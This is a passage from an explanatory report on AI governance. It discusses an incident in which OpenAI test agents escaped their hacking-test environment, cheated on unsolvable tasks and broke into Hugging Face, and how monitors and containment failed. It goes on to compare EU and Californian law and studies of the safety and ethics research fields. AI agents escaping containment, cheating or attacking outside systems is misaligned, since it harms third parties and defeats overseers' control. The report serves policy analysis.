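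OpenAI also invited outsiders to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days of work on the company's premises. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They took no payment, though OpenAI supplied the computing for their analysis. The company gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and let them question its researchers.

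The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions to investigate, six about the models and the agents' conduct and one about the design of the test. OpenAI set the period to be examined, 26 June to 13 July, and could redact anything not yet public. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of the safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs. These exclusions are much of what Domino and Weedon mean when they complain that governance was out of scope. The agreement also excluded how the agents' behaviour had arisen in training, so the technical account has gaps as well as the institutional one.

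There was too much material for three people to read, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the break-in, to analyse the records. They found errors in its work and could not rule out that it had misled them.

The NTSB, by contrast, could examine staffing and supervision at Uber. In OpenAI's case, the public has to rely mostly on the company to explain why staff let the run continue on 27 June and who approved the restart on 7 July.

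METR has since called for independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents. It had already documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied users' intentions, left test environments or faked results. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants the researchers to be able to run the models involved and study the training data. That access would fill the technical gaps, but investigators would still need the authority to question managers.

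### What each reading explains

The missed warnings explain why the agents had so much time, but OpenAI attributes their leaving the test environment partly to training, which had sometimes rewarded models for cheating. Attempts to probe forbidden parts of the system became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model.

The design of the test made this worse. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may have had no solution. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the incident, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. This correlation suggests that agents were more likely to cheat when they had no honest way to succeed, although the unsolved tasks may have differed in other ways.

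An organisation that took every warning seriously could still have failed if it did not understand this. On 5 July, OpenAI's staff shut down the compromised service and blocked the weaknesses they had found. The tests resumed two days later with the same main model, and by 8 July agents had found another way onto the internet. Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, told Axios that relying only on secure test environments was a "losing battle", because agents with the same motives would be much more capable in six months (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*).

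But the agents' training does not explain why the run continued after 27 June, why the monitors covered coding agents but not hacking tests, or why OpenAI ran the tests without the protections it gives customers. OpenAI had deliberately removed some of those protections to measure the models' full ability. Later experiments showed that the instructions and software used in ChatGPT could cut the models' tendency to compromise outside systems more than a hundredfold. People had decided not to use an existing engineering safeguard, as Uber had when it switched off emergency braking.

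Even that safeguard might not have been enough. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 700 agents joined the attack. If a hundredfold reduction had applied to all of them equally, about seven would still have taken part.

A technical regulator would have required monitoring of every test with models this capable, more than one independent barrier around them, and a safe way for an agent to give up on an impossible task. An institutional regulator would have required a rule about who must be told about an escape, a named person with the power to stop the tests, and a report to the authorities after 5 July. That report could have brought in an outsider six days before the break-in at Hugging Face.

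OpenAI has since adopted many of these measures. It now requires monitoring when it trains or tests models that have access to tools and are at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If that rule had applied to the alert of 27 June, staff would probably have stopped the run, but it might not have stayed stopped unless someone worked out why the agents kept escaping.

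Cotra's conclusion draws on both readings. She wants a new science that removes models' motivation to cheat, and uniformly enforced minimum standards. A regulator would need the science to know which behaviour to require, and without enforcement, a company that stopped its tests to investigate could fall behind one that continued.

### Harm without a customer

Officials have tried to use consumer law against OpenAI in both cases. The eight states mention the break-in in their complaints, and Iowa makes a separate claim about agent testing. Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed the company to find out whether its controls and oversight broke consumer-protection law (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*). European officials are also investigating, though Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers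 dispute how far the EU's AI Act reaches.

Consumer law suits the chatbot cases because they involve a seller, a product and users. The claims may fail, but a court can begin by asking what the company promised, how it designed the product and what happened to the person who used it.

Hugging Face was not using the agents that attacked it. OpenAI (2026) says that the main model was a research prototype it never intended to release, and that the test copies of GPT-5.6 Sol ran with reduced safeguards. A regulator whose powers began when a company sold or deployed a system could have acted on the chatbots before they reached a child, but not on the agents before they reached Hugging Face, because the agents caused harm without being deployed.

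## What laws and safety institutes regulate

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, regulates both the uses of AI systems and the most capable models, so it reflects both sides of the dispute. Other governments have often regulated only one of these, or written a separate law for each. The Hugging Face break-in has become an early test of whether the EU's Act applies to an agent that its developer never put on sale.

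A legal text is good evidence of what a government decided to regulate, but weaker evidence of why. For example, the EU based the AI Act on its power to make rules for its single market, which favours rules about products regardless of what legislators think about safety.

In the table, a provider is a firm that develops an AI system or model and puts it on the market, and a deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system in its work.

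| Instrument | Thing regulated | Harms covered | Who bears the duty | Proof demanded | Injured person's remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | AI systems in listed areas such as hiring, or in regulated products | Harm to health, safety and fundamental rights | Providers and deployers | Conformity assessment, risk management, logs, human oversight | A complaint to a regulator and, for most listed uses, an explanation |
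| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | The most capable general-purpose models | Large-scale harm to health, security, rights or society | Providers | Model evaluations, adversarial tests, incident reports | No claim of her own |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Defective products, including software | Death, injury, damage to property or private data | Manufacturers, sometimes importers and others | The claimant must show defect, damage and cause, with some help from the court | Compensation without proof of fault |
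| California SB 53 | Frontier models | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident | Frontier developers, chiefly those with revenue above $500 million | A published framework, model reports, incident reports | None; the attorney general can seek penalties |
| California SB 243 | Companion chatbots | Suicide, self-harm, mistaking a chatbot for a person, sexual content for children | Operators | A published protocol, notices to users, yearly reports | A lawsuit, for at least $1,000 per violation |
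| China's AI Safety Governance Framework | AI from development to use | Technical faults, misuse, job losses, loss of control | Developers, service providers and users | Recommended measures only | None |
| White House Accord | Companies' internal controls | Those that the controls should catch | Six companies | Outside audits | None |

Both Californian laws took effect in January 2026. The revised Product Liability Directive covers products that firms put on the market after 9 December 2026. China's framework is guidance. A national standards committee published its second edition in September 2025. The Accord is a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum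 standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

What a law regulates and which harms it addresses are separate choices. The EU regulates models partly because of the harm they may do to ordinary people. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) lists discrimination and disinformation at scale as systemic risks, alongside weapons development and loss of control. The EU also regulates uses of AI, largely through engineering requirements. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, describes the high-risk requirements as a response to risks "inherent to AI systems", including bias, poor accuracy and vulnerability to attack. Duties about staff and procedure fall mainly on deployers. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must follow the provider's instructions, arrange competent human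 oversight, keep logs for at least six months and inform the people affected.

Remedies correspond more closely to what each instrument targets. Only the Product Liability Directive and SB 243 let an injured person claim money, and both concern products that people use. The instruments aimed at frontier developers let officials demand documents or penalties, except for the Accord, which relies on the companies to keep their commitments.

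### Why legislators regulate models

Officials can find a frontier developer much more easily than they can find everyone who uses its model, and they can measure how much computation went into training. Under the AI Act (in the text published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya), a general-purpose model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or individual calculations. The threshold in SB 53 is ten times higher, at 10^26.

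A developer with 10,000 chips that each average 400 trillion operations a second can perform 4 × 10^18 operations a second. Training a model at that rate would pass the European threshold after about 29 days and the Californian one after about 290 days. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* records that European legislators reasoned that developers have to plan their training and allocate computing power in advance. A developer must therefore notify the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises models, within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the European threshold.

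However, computing power is a rough measure of danger. If better methods halved the computing needed for a given ability every year, after three years a developer could match a model at the threshold with an eighth of the operations, and the presumption would not apply to the new model. The Act requires the Commission to adjust the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve. The Commission also recognises that a model below the threshold may pose systemic risks because of its reach or its scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps.

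### Why they regulate uses

The European threshold would have missed Uber's driving software, the Dutch risk model and the American model that underestimated Black patients' needs. All three were small, specialised systems that were dangerous because of where people used them. The AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes decisions about public benefits, so the Act would cover the hypothetical benefits agency however little computing power its model needed.

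A European copy of Robodebt might not count as AI under the EU AI Act. The Act defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to generate its output, whereas people wrote Robodebt's averaging formula themselves. Data protection law restricts some decisions that a computer makes alone, but legislators who start from the harm they want to prevent may want a law on automated decisions in general.

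A regulator can intervene at several points between a model's training data and an injury, including the model, the product, and the deployer's procedures and staff training. Europe's new ban on sexual deepfakes intervenes at more than one of these points. It has applied since 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, and covers realistic intimate images of identifiable people who have not consented, as well as child sexual abuse material.

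A provider breaks the ban if it sells a system intended for making such images. It also breaks the ban if its system lacks reasonable safeguards and people can foreseeably and repeatedly use it to make them. Legislators suggest cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abusive users. A deployer breaks the ban by using any system to make such images, even if it has to get around good safeguards to do so.

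A model cannot determine who has consented to an intimate image, as Narayanan and Kapoor came to accept. The amended Act deals with this outside the model. Firms that distribute a system for making intimate images are expected to collect consent reliably and be able to prove it. Developers remain free to build the underlying ability to generate and alter images. The ban is therefore a fairly good example of a rule that starts with the injury and assigns duties according to what each firm in the chain can do about it.

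### The rules that Europe postponed

The EU's rules for general-purpose AI models have taken effect before its rules for high-risk uses. Duties on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The rules for listed high-risk uses were due to start on that second date, but a week earlier an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027. The rules for high-risk AI in regulated products will follow on 2 August 2028. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* notes that the amendments did not delay the duties on general-purpose models.

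Officially, the delay happened because engineering standards were late, though it looks like a victory for the technical-safety position. The European Commission had asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to turn the high-risk requirements into standards by August 2025. They missed the deadline, and the Commission concluded that firms would not know what to do and authorities would not know what to check. Many countries had also been slow to set up those authorities. Companies had lobbied for a delay too, so the official reason may not be the only one.

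*Article 55*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, allows model developers to rely on a code of practice until a standard exists, or to show the Commission another adequate way of complying. Job applicants and benefit claimants are thus waiting for what Reuel and colleagues call operationalisation, the technical work of turning a goal into a checkable rule. A government that wants to protect people from harmful uses has good reason to fund that work early.

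The amendments also weakened a duty directly concerning people. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. They must now take measures to support that understanding but do not have to guarantee any particular level of it. An agency could comply by offering a course, even if its reviewers still trusted AI too much.

### Whether the AI Act covers a laboratory test

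The European Commission is examining the OpenAI break-in together with incidents in which an Anthropic model got into three outside organisations during testing. Both companies first handed over documents voluntarily, but Constantin relays a report that the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the requests to leading developers covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. One question was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

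*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) raised the question of whether the EU AI Act covers models that escape from a test. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bloomberg's sources expect formal investigations to open in December or January. The Commission says only that it has asked for information and is assessing the replies. It could fine a company up to 3 per cent of its yearly sales if it found a violation.

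The companies' best defence is that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". OpenAI calls the main model in the break-in a research prototype, so on a literal reading the Act did not apply to it.

The Commission could reply that Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's development. That duty would do little if everything before release were exempt. The companies could answer that the duty covers only the development of models that later reach the market. The Commission's case might be easier for GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved, if OpenAI had already put it on the market, because the exemption does not obviously extend to test copies of a commercial product.

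The timing is another difficulty, because the agents broke into Hugging Face about three weeks before the Commission's enforcement powers began. The duties already applied, but a case may depend on whether the Commission can punish conduct from before August or must rely on what the companies did afterwards.

California's SB 53 comes closer to regulating the laboratory, because it requires large frontier developers to assess catastrophic risks from using their models internally and send summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services. They must also report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But most kinds of incident the law covers involve death, bodily injury or a catastrophe, and the break-in at Hugging Face physically hurt nobody.

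The escape of OpenAI's agents might fit one other kind of incident. As Singhal describes it, the law counts a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls, if this materially raises catastrophic risk. It excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it. OpenAI's agents escaped during an evaluation designed to measure hacking, so a lawyer could argue that the exclusion does not apply. A simpler rule would require a report whenever an agent gets out of a test environment, even if nobody is hurt.

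### What the claimant could do

Suppose the benefits agency is in Europe and wrongly stops a woman's payments. Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, she can ask the agency to explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 85 Right to Lodge a Complaint with a Market Surveillance Authority* sets out her right to complain to the authority that supervises AI products. The authority must take her complaint into account in its supervision, but neither article entitles her to the missed payments.

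Even the right to an explanation may be delayed. The amendments did not postpone Article 86, which grants that right, but it applies only to systems classified as high-risk, and the amendments postponed the classification rules until December 2027. The agency could argue that until then it has no high-risk system to explain.

The Product Liability Directive would not help her either. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm and damage to property or private data. Its preamble excludes claims based only on lost income, discrimination or invasion of privacy, which make up much of what supporters of the human-safety position call social harm. The Commission had proposed a separate directive to make some other claims over AI easier to prove, but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw it.

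The directive is more useful to the family of someone injured by a chatbot. They need not prove that the company was careless, and a court can order it to disclose evidence. If the technology's complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or a causal link once the claimant has shown that one is likely. This moves partway towards Singhal's idea of reversing the burden of proof. The directive would not have helped Hugging Face, because only individuals can claim under it.

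SB 243 gives Californians a more specific claim. Anyone injured by an operator's violation of SB 243 can sue, for example if a companion chatbot had no protocol for dealing with talk of suicide. Every three hours, the operator must also remind users it knows to be children that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. But an operator that has a protocol and sends the reminders has met these duties even if a child comes to harm, and the family would then need another legal basis to sue.

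For everything else, the AI Act relies on older law. Recital 170, which Springlex reproduces, states that Union and national law "already provide effective remedies" to people whom AI systems harm. The Dutch benefits scandal gives reason to doubt this. Parents could use national courts and discrimination law, yet the highest administrative court upheld the harsh repayment rules for years. An explanation of the risk score might have helped them prove discrimination, but they also needed a judge willing to say that the repayment was out of proportion to the mistake.

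### From "Safety" to "Security" in Britain

Britain has no general AI law, so its AI Security Institute is the clearest evidence of what the government wants to examine. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed it from the AI Safety Institute in February 2025. The government announced that the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute also gained a criminal misuse team, run jointly with the interior ministry, that works on subjects including AI-generated images of child abuse.

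The institute's work changed less than its new name suggests. It had focused mostly on dangerous capabilities from the start, although its 2023 founding paper also listed harm to society as a subject it would study. Since the renaming, it has continued to publish research on political persuasion and people's emotional reliance on chatbots. Discrimination by an AI system is still illegal in Britain, and the equality and data protection regulators can act on it.

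Even so, the government body with early access to unreleased models no longer focuses on bias. If a new model treated job applicants differently by race, the equality regulator would probably find out only after employers had started using it. The United States made a similar change in June 2025, when it renamed its own AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

### New York's audit law

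New York City has tried a use-based law of the kind Europe postponed. Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, forbids employers to use certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. Employers must publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates in advance that the tool will be used.

The audit compares how often the tool selects people of each sex and ethnic group. Suppose it recommends 60 of every 100 men and 42 of every 100 women. Dividing 42 by 60 gives an impact ratio of 0.70 for women. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.80 as a warning sign of discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. The employer can publish the 0.70 ratio and keep using the tool, though it might face a claim under other laws.

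In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues tested compliance by having 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law, because it covers only tools that replace or substantially assist a human decision, and each employer judges whether its own tool does so. An outside observer can't tell whether an employer with no audit report is breaking the law, uses no such tool, or has decided that its recruiters' discretion takes it outside the rules.

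The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, assessed the city's enforcement in a December 2025 report. The responsible city department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in about two years. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools did not reach the right place.

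Few people complained, probably because rejected applicants seldom know that software scored them, and employers had failed to post the notices that should tell them. A regulator that waits for complaints will therefore tend to receive the fewest about employers that hide their use of such software.

The law also had technical problems. For *Auditing Work* (2024), Lara Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 people who worked on or studied these audits. They found that the law did not define the tools or the auditors clearly enough, and that auditors struggled to get data from the vendors who built the software. These are examples of the operationalisation and access problems that Reuel and colleagues describe. New York's experience is evidence against a weak version of the institutional remedy, in which the regulated firm decides whether the law applies to it and nobody checks. It is less informative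 about a law with a public register of tools and inspectors who can demand the data.

### Whether developers keep their own promises

Frontier safety frameworks have a similar weakness, since the developer writes the rules and usually judges whether it has complied. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Jennifer Wang and colleagues, is the broadest comparison of AI companies' promises with their conduct. It scored 16 companies on an earlier set of voluntary commitments, made to the Biden White House from 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, but the average was about 50 per cent. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on protecting their models' weights from theft.

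Those scores measure what companies disclosed. A company that protected its model weights well but didn't disclose this would get the same zero as one that left them exposed, so the study is better evidence about transparency than about security. The study is still a reason to examine who audits the 2026 Accord and whether the public can read the results.

Evidence on the frameworks comes mostly from single cases. Anthropic acted on its threshold in May 2025, when it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help someone make a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon and added the stricter safeguards that its policy required. But shortly beforehand, it had narrowed the policy so that the required security no longer had to withstand sophisticated insiders. In February 2026, as *Time* reported, it also dropped a promise not to train more capable models unless it could guarantee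 adequate safeguards in advance. Some of what Anthropic considers necessary now appears in the policy as a recommendation for the whole industry.

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model with high cyber capability, without the safeguards against misalignment that the framework required. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were necessary only for a model that could also act autonomously over long periods. Outsiders could read the disputed sentence, but OpenAI had written it and held most of the evidence about the model.

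GPT-6.2 Astra raises a similar difficulty. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework called for halting development at the "Critical" level until the company had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra with that rating in cybersecurity. An outsider can check whether the company had written down such safeguards by then. It is harder to judge whether they were good enough, and the AI Security Institute's tests do not show this because they were run with the safeguards switched off.

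These cases suggest that developers act on their frameworks but also revise or reinterpret them when a promise becomes burdensome. Some revisions are sensible, because a threshold written in 2023 may not suit a model built in 2026. A fair test of compliance would therefore compare each release with the framework in force when training began, and list every later change to that framework.

California's SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its published framework. If the developer materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, but the law doesn't require the new version to be as strict as the old one. The maximum penalty for a violation is $1 million, which is 0.2 per cent of yearly revenue for the smallest company in the "large" category. Europe's maximum of 3 per cent would cost the same company $15 million.

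## Studies of the field and surveys of opinion

Critics often explain laws like SB 53 with two factual claims: that warnings of catastrophe have drawn attention away from present harms, and that companies encourage talk of "safety" because it serves them. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2025) make the first claim in *AI going rogue?*, calling speculation about existential risk detrimental to the regulation that present harms require. They review the assumptions behind such speculation and explain how the distraction might work, but they don't measure it.

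"Attention" could mean researchers' time, donors' money, public concern or officials' working hours. Warnings of catastrophe might use up one of these without affecting the rest, so evidence about one is weak evidence about the others.

### What safety researchers study

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) describe AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group that shares values and ways of producing knowledge. They trace its ideas to effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good), longtermism (which gives great moral weight to the distant future), and the study of existential risk. They examine how the community passes these ideas on through web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions.

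The community also received large sums in 2022 from the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried through the FTX Future Fund, which closed when his exchange went bankrupt. According to Ahmed and colleagues, many of the grants extended the community's influence on how outsiders think about AI.

This is good evidence that people worried about existential risk paid for much of the field's growth, but weaker evidence that they took money from anyone else. A donor who gives to AI safety for longtermist reasons might otherwise have funded pandemic research rather than audits of hiring software. Despite these shared origins, interviews with 17 safety experts in *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) revealed a field more divided than an outsider might expect.

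For *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) searched two databases of mainly peer-reviewed research, followed references from 11 influential papers, and selected 383 papers after reading the results. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as wrongly labelled examples in a classifier's training data. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour and included the few papers on existential risk. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh concluded that AI safety is largely a continuation of ordinary safety engineering.

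Their method somewhat favoured that conclusion. One of their three safety search terms was "robust", which brings in many papers on noisy data. They also closed the search on 1 November 2023, the day the Bletchley summit opened, so they missed the field's fastest growth. Much of this work also appears outside peer-reviewed journals. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes how researchers worried about existential risk have built their own intellectual ecosystem outside academia.

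The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Ahmed and colleagues studied the forums, funders and competitions of one movement, while Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh studied papers by anyone who worked on making AI safe, many of whom may never have visited those forums.

Work on present technical problems also differs from work on present social harms. A paper on robustness might help the benefits agency's model handle a badly scanned payslip, but it would not examine what happens to a claimant whose payments stop.

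Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, measured that difference. They used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025:

| | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Number in 2020 (share of all papers) | 34 (0.5%) | 318 (4.6%) |
| Number in 2025 (share of all papers) | 1,282 (6.4%) | 1,213 (6.0%) |
| Abstract mentions harm to people or social groups | 11.3% | 77.8% |
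| Relies on automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Includes a study of people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Includes an audit of a system | 0.4% | 4.9% |

Ethics research's share of papers at these conferences rose slightly, and the number of ethics papers nearly quadrupled, which suggests that safety research did not crowd it out. Safety and ethics together grew from about 5 to 12 per cent of all papers, so the share of other subjects fell. A count of papers cannot show whether ethics would have grown faster without competition from safety.

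The 11.3 per cent figure is hard to interpret, partly because Silva and Oduro did not count catastrophic risk by itself as a harm to people or groups. A paper on stopping a model from helping to build a biological weapon could therefore be counted as mentioning no harm to people. They also defined safety narrowly, as work on misalignment, misuse and loss of control in highly capable systems, and put most research on social bias under ethics. They acknowledge that this choice produces part of the contrast.

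They therefore added a check that did not depend on the categories. Of the 254 papers they found that focused on race, only three described racial harm in the vocabulary of safety. Some of the others concerned harm done by safety measures. For example, filters for toxic language can work badly for speakers of African American English, but the researchers who discovered this presented it as an ethics issue. An engineer who read only the safety papers could easily miss this fault.

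Catastrophe was almost as rare a topic as race in the safety papers. Only 28 of the 2,182, or 1.3 per cent, were mainly about controlling untrustworthy models, scheming, evaluating dangerous capabilities or biological risk. Nearly three-quarters dealt with interpreting models, red teaming them or training them to behave as instructed. These figures don't support the idea that academic safety researchers have left present harms to study extinction, though the conferences are a poor guide to what companies' own safety teams do.

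### Whether the two communities work together

A field can neglect a harm because nobody in it knows the people who study that harm. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, tested how separate safety and ethics researchers are by looking at who writes papers together. From 102,329 papers at twelve conferences, they selected 6,442 on safety or ethics, using a keyword list for each field and then a language model. Only 9.5 per cent of the selected papers matched keywords from both lists, and 83.1 per cent of the links between co-authors joined two people in the same field.

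These collaborations between safety and ethics researchers must include people who had worked on both subjects but whom Roytburg and Miller had assigned to one side. They describe the collaborators as working exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics, but two such people from opposite sides could never have written a paper together, because the joint paper would itself count as work on the other subject for at least one of them. Of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 51 per cent had worked on both subjects.

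The measure also exaggerates the divide because it labels authors by the subjects of their papers, and a joint paper counts towards the label of everyone who wrote it. Co-authors would therefore tend to share a label even if they had chosen each other without regard to subject.

Roytburg and Miller also call the connections between the safety and ethics communities fragile, because 5 per cent of authors lie on 88.1 per cent of the shortest paths between the two. But when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4 per cent. Links across almost any division of this network would therefore depend on a few highly connected people.

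Their less dramatic but best evidence of separation is that 16.9 per cent of ethics researchers can be reached from a safety researcher within five co-authorship steps, compared with 21.5 per cent when the labels are shuffled. The communities are somewhat further apart than they would be by chance.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh later compared the content of the two literatures in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026). They took 1,770 papers from the two main ethics conferences and 1,780 safety papers, this time including work from 35 laboratories and other organisations. Both sets of papers covered models that nobody can explain, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance and malicious use. The ethics papers were almost the only ones to cover surveillance and control of workers by algorithm, or people who cannot challenge an automated decision. Outsiders who tamper with an agent's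 reward signals, and agents that repeatedly improve themselves, appeared almost only in the safety papers.

They also found that the abstracts were becoming more alike, mainly because safety abstracts were moving towards ethics ones. Silva and Oduro found no such shift in the abstracts' topics. The share of safety papers that mentioned social harm was 10.6 per cent in 2020–22 and 11.3 per cent in 2023–25. Both results could be correct, since abstracts can become more alike because researchers in both fields now study language models or, as Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh suggest, because researchers use AI to help write them. Similar wording does little to help a claimant who wants to appeal if safety researchers still leave appeals to others.

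### Whether warnings of catastrophe reduce other worries

The public version of the distraction claim is easier to test, because researchers can show people a warning and see how they respond. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi did this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). Across three online experiments, 10,800 people in the United States and Britain read news headlines and then rated their concern about various risks. Some headlines presented AI as a catastrophic risk, some described its immediate effects on society, such as bias, and others described its benefits.

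Hoes and Gilardi found that headlines about AI catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. Participants were much more concerned about immediate harms, whichever headlines they had read. The researchers had registered their plans in advance, which makes it less likely that they picked out a convenient result.

This is strong evidence against one simple form of the claim, that readers have a fixed amount of worry and a frightening headline uses it up. It is weaker evidence about the effect of hearing such warnings for years. Participants can also tick "very concerned" next to every risk on the list, whereas editors have a limited number of front pages and ministers a limited number of bills. Millar's complaint was about research funding, where a pound spent on one project cannot go to another.

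The best available evidence about officials comes from their decisions. The *International AI Safety Report* dropped bias and privacy in 2026, and Britain's AI Security Institute announced in 2025 that it would not focus on bias. Both projects narrowed their scope towards severe risks, as critics had feared. But it isn't clear that warnings of catastrophe left work on bias worse off overall. Governments set up both projects largely because they were worried about frontier AI, and without those worries there might have been no institute to study bias.

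A better test of distraction would compare what governments and foundations spent on discrimination, labour and privacy with what they spent on frontier risks, before and after 2023, and would include interviews with the people who set the budgets. If spending on discrimination, labour and privacy fell while spending on frontier risks rose, and officials said the cuts had funded the increase, that would show distraction in the sense that matters to regulators.

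### What people say they are worried about

Opinion surveys usually ask how concerned people are about each harm separately, and seldom ask which harm should come first. The two questions can give different results. Suppose that 80 of 100 people are very concerned about biased decisions and 60 are very concerned about loss of control. All 60 might want the government to deal with loss of control first, because they think it less likely but far worse. A majority would then give priority to the harm that fewer people were very concerned about, though a newspaper might report from the same survey that the public puts bias first.

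For *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Pew Research Center asked 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts how concerned they were about a list of possible problems. In both groups, 55 per cent were extremely or very concerned about bias in decisions made by AI. Job losses greatly worried 56 per cent of the public but only 25 per cent of the experts. The list consisted of fairly familiar social harms, so the answers cannot show how people would weigh those harms against extinction.

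For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. They asked how much concern eleven scenarios, covering both kinds of harm, deserved over the next thirty years. Eighty-six per cent of respondents said the spread of false information deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern. Seventy-three per cent said the same about dangerous groups using AI to make tools such as engineered viruses, and 71 per cent about worsening economic inequality. Most AI researchers evidently don't think they must dismiss one kind of harm to take the other seriously.

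Grace and colleagues also asked whether society should prioritise AI safety research more than it did at the time, and 70 per cent said it should. This result doesn't settle the dispute, because their definition covered any research aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI rather than improving its capabilities. A respondent who wanted more work on discrimination and one who wanted more work on loss of control could both have said yes.

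Small changes in wording also affect the answers. Depending on how Grace and colleagues phrased the question, between 38 and 51 per cent of researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance that advanced AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Campaigners could therefore truthfully cite the survey for or against the claim that most researchers put the risk at 10 per cent or more.

Silva and Oduro quote the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2023 that the possibility of digital intelligence replacing humans was "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination". At least one influential scientist therefore ranks the harms in the way critics object to, though the quote doesn't show how many of his colleagues agree.

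Both surveys are also old. Pew finished its interviews in 2024, and Grace and colleagues did theirs in 2023, long before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face or state governments sued over chatbots. Either event could have changed people's minds. In a useful new survey, respondents would have to choose between priorities, for instance by dividing £100 million between inspecting the systems that decide on benefits and testing frontier models, and then explain their choice. Someone who fears loss of control most might still give the money to benefits inspectors because she thinks they would know how to use it.

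### What company language shows about motive

The claim that "safety" serves companies can mean that they choose the word to avoid regulation or liability, or that the word helps them do so whatever they intend. Khlaaf and West, for example, argue that AI developers have weakened a term engineers once used strictly.

In *What is Safety?*, De, Lima and Zou (2026) examined the language OpenAI, Google and Anthropic use on their websites. They chose these companies because their chatbots are popular, and searched each site for seven words, including "safety", "harm", "trust" and "accountability". They took the top 25 relevant results from each site, which gave them 75 documents by July 2025: 38 updates, 28 opinion pieces, and nine help or research pages.

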